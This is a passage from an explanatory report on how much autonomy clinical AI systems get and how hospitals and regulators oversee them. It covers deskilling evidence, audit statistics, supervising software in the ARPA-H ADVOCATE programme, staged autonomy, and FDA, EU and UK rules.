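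A hospital could look for nominal review by recording how often clinicians overrule the software. A low rate by itself could mean either excellent software or inattentive clinicians. But if an independent check of a random sample shows that the software is wrong in 4% of cases, and clinicians overrule it in only 1%, then three-quarters of its errors are getting through even if clinicians are right every time they overrule it. The radiology editorial suggests that radiologists form their own opinion before they see the AI's. If the hospital stores that first opinion, it can also measure how often radiologists change their minds after seeing the AI's, and whether the changes are for the better.

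### Losing the ability to take work back

When a drift monitor raises an alarm, a hospital may want its clinicians to take over from the software. They can do so only if the hospital still employs enough of them and they can still do the work. Otherwise the software's role has become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

In *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues distinguish deskilling, in which clinicians lose a skill because they no longer practise it, from upskilling inhibition, in which trainees never acquire it. Jia and colleagues saw the second danger in taking simple cases away from trainees. A whole profession can become fragile if nobody remembers how to work without AI. But this literature contains few measurements. The 22 papers in the systematic part of the review are mostly interview studies, other reviews and opinion pieces.

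The best-known measurement comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez appraises, compared colonoscopies performed without the AI in the three months before it became routine and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

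This was an observational study, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. After the AI was introduced, the endoscopists used it for only some patients, and those examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss of skill.

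Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
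|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced group did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. The experienced group also showed no significant change, but its margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a drop nearly as large as the Polish one.

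The two results may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the work of six endoscopists and reported better quality measures among those who had trained with AI.

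There is some early, conflicting evidence that clinicians lose skills, while loss of staff is still a prediction. A service could lose staff even when the expansion of the software's role was justified. If a screening service responded to the 44% lower workload in MASAI by employing fewer readers, it couldn't quickly return to the old system. A hospital could monitor both risks by regularly testing its clinicians without AI and comparing the number of qualified staff with the number it would need if the software stopped. If 1,000 X-rays arrive every day, the software clears 400 and each radiologist can read 100, the hospital needs six radiologists with the software and ten without it.

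### Updates that add abilities

An update can suddenly enlarge a system's role. One documented case is the AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. A 2025 report from the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medicines and devices regulator, noted that according to users, scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments that the clinician hadn't mentioned, although developers said scribes weren't medical devices because they only summarised. RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* quotes the report's conclusion that scribes which do this need approval before sale and that companies were "potentially" supplying them illegally. Most scribes had no such features at the time, according to Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*.

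Letting a scribe enter orders in the patient's record would be a larger change than letting it propose a diagnosis, which is still only advice. The scribe could then move from the lowest level of autonomy to the highest with no change in its accuracy. Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology* reports that, under British regulators' 2026 guidance, a scribe that places orders without a clinician's review counts as a medical device. The guidance isn't evidence that scribes already place orders, so their added abilities are better documented than added permission to act on records.

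The TGA expects developers to check regularly whether their changes have turned a product into a medical device, and it doesn't accept a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the product's features suggest otherwise. Since updates can arrive unannounced, a hospital could also keep its own list of what the software produces, which records it can read, and what it can write or order. Each month, the hospital could check the list against the software's actual outputs and access settings.

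### The case for more autonomy

Giving a system too little independence can also harm patients. Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that in the United States only licensed prescribers can renew prescriptions, that rural areas are increasingly short of clinicians, and that doctors don't get paid for renewals that patients request by email. Someone who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets.

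Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) that for tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments, AI alone is likely to be better than physicians with or without AI, and that physicians who try to correct its errors will probably make its results worse. Their main evidence, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

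*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4.

It may seem odd that people both accept wrong advice and reject right advice, but either can happen when they can't tell which is which. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and h the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The accuracy after review is

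a + (1 − a) × c − a × h,

so review helps only if c/h is greater than a/(1 − a). For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. If the AI is right 60% of the time, 1.5 times is enough.

Suppose reviewers correct 30% of an AI's errors and change 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones. They would lower accuracy from 95% to about 93.7% on familiar patients but raise it from 60% to 70.2% on unfamiliar ones. If only 1% of patients were unfamiliar, an experiment on all patients would correctly show that reviewers do harm on average, but that would be a poor reason to remove them from the unfamiliar cases. Emanuel and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where a system can reliably identify unfamiliar patients, which current detectors often can't do.

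Emanuel and colleagues admit that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including some of patients with atypical features. Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in the answer, since Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The American Medical Association disagrees with them. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that for now "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

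They expect the gap between AI and physicians to widen, partly because AI is eroding physicians' skills. If that is true, autonomy creep could reinforce itself, because each increase in the software's role would make the next one look more justified even if the software hadn't improved. The evidence for such erosion is still mainly the Polish study, and the Norwegian trial didn't find it.

Their stronger point is that demanding proof before any autonomy could prevent anyone from getting that proof, because liability, regulation and payment rules limit tests of AI acting alone on real patients. Trials are still possible, though. In a randomised trial published in 2023, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients under standard care took more than 56. A limited permission like Utah's can also produce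 evidence if someone independent measures patient outcomes.

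## Overseeing systems when no one approves each decision

A hospital can oversee a system that acts alone by measuring patients' outcomes, but this can take months to reveal a problem. A clinician could instead approve every decision before it takes effect, which ends the system's autonomy, or review every decision afterwards. The hospital could also audit a random sample of decisions, rely on another professional such as a pharmacist to notice mistakes, or run a second program to monitor the first.

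In an invented example, a service renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and gets 10 of them wrong. A clinician takes five minutes to review a renewal and catches half of the mistakes. A pharmacist, who checks every prescription before dispensing it anyway, catches 3 of the 10. A supervising program flags 6 of them, along with 5% of the correct renewals, and a clinician then reviews everything it flags.

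| Arrangement | Mistakes found per month, of 10 | When | Extra clinician time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every renewal | 5 | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | 167 hours |
| Later review of every renewal | 5 | Days or weeks afterwards | 167 hours |
| Audit of 50 random renewals | about 0.1 | Up to a month afterwards | 4 hours |
| Pharmacist's usual check | 3 | Before the patient gets the drug | None |
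| Supervising program | up to 6 | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | 9 hours |

The audit measures how often the system is wrong, but it does almost nothing for the ten patients because it covers only one renewal in 40. The pharmacist and the program protect patients better for the time they take, though how well they work together depends on whether they miss the same mistakes. If their misses are unrelated, 28% of mistakes get past both (0.7 × 0.4), compared with 40% if the pharmacist notices only mistakes that the program has already flagged.

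### Holding advice until a doctor signs off

Google tested advance approval by physicians with g-AMIE, a version of its conversational diagnostic system AMIE. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how g-AMIE interviews a patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or personal advice. A second program checks each reply and rewrites any that breaks this rule. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

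In 60 scenarios played by patient actors, the researchers compared g-AMIE with 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restrictions. The leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of g-AMIE's cases, 53.3% of the physicians' and 63.3% of the other group's. Supervising physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

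The benefit of the supervision is less clear. Independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing and found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans. The edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. But supervisors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they often added a needed referral to more urgent care. They may also have made edits for billing or for other doctors, which the raters had no reason to reward.

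Supervision took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could oversee about 1.7 times as many patients as they could consult with directly. That would help a busy clinic, but its capacity would still depend on how many doctors it has. The supervisors also said that reviewing the notes took a lot of effort, perhaps because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than those written by humans.

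Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who had no training in withholding advice and don't normally work by text. But g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old. A stronger model would leave supervisors fewer mistakes to correct, but they would still have to read every note to find them.

### The case against relying on the clinician

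A doctor's approval is a useful check only if the doctor has the time and incentive to disagree with the software. *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), argues that doctors often have neither. In its example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Going along with the tool could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overruling it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and the doctor may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. The article concludes that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe.

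The thyroid tool at least gives the doctor something to disagree with. When software clears a patient, a doctor risks little by ordering another test, but gets no warning that would prompt one.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price argues that much of the governance of medical AI falls to whichever clinician is in the room. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he thinks rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings. For now, he would give clinicians narrow, clearly defined tasks, with training and support. In the long run, he thinks regulators should evaluate AI systems as independent tools that work without constant supervision, so that developers can't excuse a weak product by saying a doctor will catch its mistakes.

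Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* viewpoint that time pressure and automation bias often make oversight "symbolic rather than substantive" (quoted in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). They want the organisations that design and deploy these tools to bear more of the liability, and communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems. They also point out that many poorer countries have too few clinicians for continuous supervision to be realistic.

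One reply is that supervision fails because hospitals do it badly. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary arguing that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Hospitals can at least calculate the time needed. Approving the 2,000 renewals in the example would take 167 hours a month, roughly one clinician's full-time job, so a hospital that gives the task to doctors with full clinics has not met the time requirement.

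Accepting the criticism also doesn't require removing the clinician. Yin and Ho (2026), in *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, agree that a doctor who makes hundreds of decisions a day can't scrutinise every output, and that fluent explanations can hide errors. They call for governance committees and continuing audits, but think AI should not decide alone at present. Practising doctors seem to agree. In a Sermo survey described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said doctors should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. The survey is good evidence of what doctors would accept, but it doesn't show which arrangement is safer.

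The BMJ argument is convincing within limits. A doctor's signature is weak evidence that a decision is safe, but it may still be better than no check, particularly for unfamiliar patients.

### Dividing the work instead

If doctors and software do poorly when they work on the same case, a hospital could give them separate jobs. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research propose this for radiology. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes part of the evidence, a study by Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone had a better AUROC than 78% of the radiologists, but its help did not improve their performance on average. They gave its answers too little weight, which is called automation neglect. Help was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's prediction was confident, while uncertain predictions made radiologists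 worse.

RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three ways to divide work between radiologists and AI. The AI can prepare the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, before a radiologist interprets the images. A radiologist can interpret the images first and leave the report and follow-up recommendations to the AI. Or the hospital can allocate whole cases to the AI, a radiologist or both, as Jia and colleagues also suggest. A hospital might switch between these arrangements during the day. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes with openly shared results, and perhaps independent bodies to certify that a system works in practice.

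Other evidence is more favourable to collaboration. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 systematic review, found that people reading X-rays with AI help had disease detection rates 3.6 to 13 percentage points higher than people without it. It rated the evidence for the direction of this effect as moderate, and the evidence on AI reading X-rays alone as low. Some of the gains were among readers who weren't radiologists, which may be why the study of 227 radiologists had different results.

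*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a Northwestern University radiology laboratory, argues that medicine needs "AI teammates, not AI doctors", but accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume tasks such as ChestLink's clearing of normal X-rays. Rajpurkar and Topol also use the clearing of normal results as an example, and they don't favour complete automation either. The disagreement is about the remaining cases, and whether doctors do better if they see the AI's opinion.

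Allocation has the same gap as deferral based on confidence. Rajpurkar's version gives the AI the cases it is confident about, so no radiologist would see a mistake the AI was confident about unless someone checked the AI's cases later.

### Checking afterwards

Doctors can review a system's replies soon after patients receive them. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan that doesn't handle high-risk conversations. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can correct a reply or take over the conversation. This review limits how long a patient might act on bad advice, but it needs about as many doctors as approving each reply beforehand.

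Slower review suits decisions that do harm gradually and are easy to reverse. If a system wrongly renews a blood pressure drug, a phone call a week later may prevent most of the harm. The reviewer may even make a better decision than someone who had to approve the renewal at once, because new blood test results may have arrived by then. But a review a week later can't prevent a severe reaction to the first dose of a drug.

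A pharmacist can step in before the first dose. The pharmacist works from different records than the AI, and those records may show a dangerous combination of drugs or an unusual dose that the AI missed. But if a renewal is wrong because the patient's kidneys are failing, the prescription will look ordinary to a pharmacist who has no kidney test results.

Doctors who supervise nurse practitioners don't always see every case. Under one common arrangement, a written agreement sets out what the practitioner may do and can provide for audits of charts or prescriptions. A hospital could oversee an autonomous system the same way, but it would need to know how much an audit can prove.

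### What a clean audit can prove

Suppose a system makes serious errors at a true rate of p, and an auditor checks n random cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

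If auditors find no errors in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At this confidence level, 300 cases without an error rule out error rates above about 1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the auditors find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The rule assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the sample is random. A company that audits its first 300 patients learns little about later patients if the service has since expanded to new groups.

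The same formula shows how often a routine audit will find anything. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance that 50 random cases contain at least one error is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

About four in five monthly audits will find no errors, even though the system is making them all the time. The chance of six clean months in a row is 22%. If the auditors recognise only half of the errors, a monthly audit will find one only 12% of the time.

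| Cases audited per month | Chance of an error in the sample at a 0.5% rate | At a 1.5% rate | Upper 95% limit after a clean month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 53% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 63% | 95% | 1.5% |
| 600 | 95% | over 99.9% | 0.5% |

With monthly audits of 50 cases, the error rate could triple and nearly half of the audits would still be clean. The sample size needed depends very little on how many decisions the system makes, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. A clinic with 2,000 renewals a month would have to check nearly a third to get the precision of the last row, but a national service with 200,000 could do it by checking 0.3%. This favours pooling audits across clinics, provided somebody also looks for clinics with unusual patients.

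Auditors can find more errors by looking where errors are likely. Suppose the system makes errors in 0.5% of cases, and an OOD detector flags 10% of cases, including half of those with errors. The error rate among flagged cases is then 2.5%, and a sample of 50 has a 72% chance of including an error. The hospital still needs to sample the other cases at random, because otherwise it would never learn about confident mistakes on patients who look ordinary.

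### Software that supervises software

Supervising software can check every decision before it takes effect. The largest attempt to build such software is part of ADVOCATE, a programme of the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). ADVOCATE also funds the clinical agent that the software would supervise. This agent would look after people with heart failure between appointments and change some prescriptions by itself.

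ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), a call for proposals, requires the supervisor to assess the risk of each proposed action and of doing nothing, along with the clinical agent's accuracy and uncertainty. The supervisor then lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning seems to be getting worse, the supervisor triggers a "hard-stop analysis" and switches the agent to a safe mode. ARPA-H says it wants to end the need for clinicians to approve every output.

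In September 2026, ARPA-H announced the teams for the four-year, $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will each develop a clinical agent. In Updoc's design, the language model can converse and propose actions, but a set of rules written by clinicians must validate every action. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the systems in their clinics, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them independently.

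Stanford University will build the supervisor, which will work in three stages, each needing more computation than the last. It will filter for outliers, then apply rules, and finally use a research agent that audits individual claims and gives its reasons. This should keep computing costs down, but if the later stages examine only what the filter flags, a filter that flags 60% of dangerous actions would let the other 40% through, however good the final auditor was.

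The programme has no clinical results yet. Under the schedule in the call for proposals, independent tests on synthetic patients begin nine months after the start, and tests with human users follow a year later. The clinical teams must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts. Large trials will then randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care.

The clinical agent must keep serious errors below 5% in the first year and below 3% in the second. The supervisor's main target is an "ability to ascertain accuracy" of more than 85% in the first year, rising to 95% in the second. If this means the share of its judgements that are right, the target is too easy, because a supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time when 3% of actions contain a serious error. Better measures would be how many serious errors the supervisor stops and how many sound actions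 it holds up. A supervisor that stopped 95% of serious errors would still let through 1.5 per 1,000 actions if the agent made errors at the 3% limit.

ARPA-H requires the supervisor to be developed and trained separately from the clinical agent, partly so that it doesn't simply agree with the agent. However, neither team is allowed to build a foundation model from scratch, so both could start from the same commercial model or from similar ones. The supervisor might then have the same weaknesses as the agent and miss its mistakes. Haider Warraich, who manages the programme, called the supervisor the harder of the two systems to build, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

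The supervising program and the clinical agent also need testing together. *Beyond autonomy* cites a Stanford study that combined the best available AI agent for each step of a diagnosis. The combination was right 67.7% of the time, while a system of individually weaker but better integrated agents reached 77.4%. Similarly, a good supervisor and a good clinical agent could work badly together, for example if the supervisor misinterprets how the agent reports uncertainty.

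### Widening autonomy in stages

Staged autonomy means widening a system's permission to act in steps, each tied to a stated test. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels. At the first, the system only watches for problems and alerts staff. At the second, it recommends actions, and humans review all its outputs. At the third, it can act directly in a few clearly defined situations, under continued supervision. The framework has no level of full autonomy.

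They would also concentrate checks on outputs where a mistake would do the most harm. Cheaper models would screen most cases and pass difficult ones to better models, so that only risky or unresolved cases reach a human. To judge whether this works, they suggest measuring how often reviewers change the system's outputs, how long each review takes and how many actions stay within the system's permissions. These measures are useful, but the framework is conceptual and doesn't set thresholds for them. It also covers how a system gains authority in much more detail than how it loses it.

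A workable stage needs a numerical entry test. If a hospital will accept serious errors in at most 0.5% of cases, it could require 600 random cases without a serious error, or allow one in about 950. It must choose the sample size in advance, because a company that keeps adding cases until the result looks good may pass by luck. The cases must also involve the tasks and patients of the next stage. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), would still require a clinician's approval for every high-impact action, which limits how much autonomy a system could gain by passing any entry test.

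The stage also needs a stopping rule, which staff should agree on before they are under pressure to keep the service running. Suppose a hospital audits 200 random cases a month and stops the system if it finds four or more errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, this would happen by chance about once every four and a half years. If the rate tripled, the rule would have a 35% chance of stopping the system each month, or 73% within three months. A hospital that finds this too slow could audit more cases or use a control chart. It should also pause the system immediately after any serious injury the system may have caused.

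Stopping is safe only if the hospital can return to the previous arrangement. For the prescription service, the simplest fallback is for the software to keep drafting renewals while a clinician approves each one. That would suddenly require another 167 hours of clinicians' time a month, so the hospital needs to know in advance who would do the work. It could practise the switch for a day each year, which would also show whether clinicians can still do it.

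Finally, a named person must be responsible for using the stopping rule. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare, says that facilities must designate qualified staff to supervise each high-risk system, with the authority and technical means to deactivate it. The named person should be able to see the audit results directly and stop the system without asking the vendor, and should have enough paid time to do this properly. Otherwise the hospital would be making one employee responsible for mistakes they have no realistic chance of catching, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues say it does to doctors.

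## What regulators require before a system may act or change

A hospital can write its own stopping rule, but regulators decide whether a company may sell a system that acts alone. A hypothetical program reads a patient's record and advises a doctor whether to renew a blood pressure drug. The company built it for non-pregnant adults with stable blood pressure and a kidney test in the past year. After two years, the company wants the program to send renewals to the pharmacy without a doctor's review. A year later, it wants to replace the program's language model.

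### When advice becomes a device

In the United States, the program might start out with no FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and it must advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, because the maker must not intend professionals to "rely primarily" on the software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

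The renewal program could pass if it shows the doctor the blood pressure readings, the kidney result and the guideline behind its advice, but ChestLink couldn't because it analyses images.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its reading of the criteria. For example, it no longer plans to enforce device rules against software merely for giving a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Then-commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA didn't ask for public comment first, which is unusual for more than minor changes.

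The new guidance still requires FDA review before the program can act alone. If no doctor reviews the renewals, the program fails the last two criteria and counts as a device. The FDA's device policies also continue to apply to software for patients, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The company would probably need to apply through the De Novo route for new kinds of device, as IDx-DR's maker did, or through the stricter premarket approval route if the FDA considered the risk high.

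Whether the FDA oversees a product depends largely on its intended use, meaning what its maker intends it to do. The FDA can infer this from more than the label. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that marketing claims or the software's functions can also bring a product under FDA oversight. A label reading "for doctors' information only" wouldn't keep a program exempt if it sent prescriptions by itself. But if doctors stopped reading the program's advice before signing, its intended use would not change, and it could keep its exemption.

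### Federal devices and state licences

FDA authorisation alone wouldn't allow the program to renew prescriptions, because the FDA regulates medical products, while states license the people who may practise medicine and prescribe drugs. The company would also need a change in state law or a waiver like the one Utah gave Doctronic.

Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the system now falls under the FDA's authority.

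The company's view has some merit, because renewing a prescription is a medical judgement that states have long regulated through licensing. Federal law also stops the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device for any condition, but that protection doesn't give a company permission to sell a new device. Utah can waive its own licensing law but not federal device law, so if Doctronic's software is a device, it also needs the FDA's permission.

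The FDA hasn't publicly settled the question. A spokesperson told Perrone in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Perrone describes its approach as hands-off.

### The FDA's latest position on chatbots

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

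The paper proposes judging risk by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The renewal program would jump from the second level to the fourth. It would also start dealing directly with patients, who may be less able than doctors to recognise its mistakes. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this may call for tighter controls.

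The company would still not know how much evidence it needs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't match levels of risk to levels of testing, or explain which functions count as devices. The FDA's paper does describe tests a company might use, beginning with standard benchmarks, then running the software silently on real cases, trying it on actors playing patients, or studying it in a clinic.

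The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. For the renewal program, the trade would make sense only if clinicians reviewed a random sample of its decisions, which is one form of monitoring the paper suggests.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 responses, with widely varying advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health-care providers' groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, supports judging risk on two scales, but its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly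 calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful tools. Formal rules may be years away. After the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took years to appear.

### Approving an update in advance

Suppose the FDA authorises the autonomous version and the company wants to replace its language model. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. The company can, however, include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and what the effects might be. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

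The plan is only as good as its tests. Suppose it allows a new model that makes no more mistakes than the old one on 3,000 stored cases, 150 of them patients with poor kidney function:

| Patients | Cases | Old model's mistakes | New model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor kidney function | 150 | 6 (4%) | 12 (8%) |
| Everyone else | 2,850 | 57 (2%) | 46 (1.6%) |
| Total | 3,000 | 63 | 58 |

The new model passes even though it is twice as dangerous for the patients most likely to be harmed. A better plan would set a separate limit for these patients and test the model on enough of them to tell whether it meets that limit.

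A change control plan must keep the product within its intended use, so a company can't use one to turn an advisory system into an autonomous one. This makes the plans a useful barrier to autonomy creep, but they don't cover changes made by others. For example, a supplier might update the language model without warning, and the FDA is asking whether contracts or technical controls could help device makers detect this. Lenz notes that under current quality rules, design changes trigger new checks after release, but performance can drift without a design change.

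### European rules on class and oversight

In the EU, the renewal program is a medical device even while it only advises doctors. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in all three classes. The renewal program might be in Class IIb, and adding blood thinners could move it to Class III.

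Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a decision could do, regardless of who makes the decision. Removing the doctor might therefore leave the software in the same class. The company would still need a new assessment, because the software's intended purpose would have changed and the existing evidence comes from a version that doctors supervised.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that lawmakers kept these duties directly applicable to medical devices but postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponement was in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

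Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of problems, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to approve each medical decision. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so people can disagree about how much is enough. The company could argue that random audits and a stop button are enough for routine renewals, while a regulator could object that stopping the system doesn't help a patient who has already taken the wrong drug.

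Under Article 26, hospitals must also appoint staff to supervise the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's intended purpose.

Replacing the language model will require a new assessment if it counts as a "substantial modification". Changes that the company planned and documented in the original assessment generally don't count, so Europe has something close to a change control plan. However, a system on the market before August 2028 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. If the company launched the autonomous version in 2027, it could avoid Article 14 until it replaced the model, which gives it a reason to delay an update that might make the program safer.

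### Britain's learner plates for AI

In Britain, the program might have entered the market as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, which manufacturers can declare for themselves. Many AI products have done so, so regulators know little about their risks and benefits, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission advises the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). It wants a new classification system and thinks some of these products may need more than self-registration.

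*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a September 2026 report that recommended authorising new AI models in stages, like learner drivers. A new model would work under close supervision and within tight limits until it had proved safe in practice. A prescription-renewal program, for example, might start with a doctor approving every renewal at a few clinics, then act alone for a few low-risk drugs.

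The commission also discussed a proposal to regulate AI agents in tiers, based on how independently they act. HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026) quotes minutes in which commissioners wanted agents "to demonstrate capability over time before being exposed to higher risk activities". They supported the idea of tiers but thought autonomy shouldn't be the only factor.

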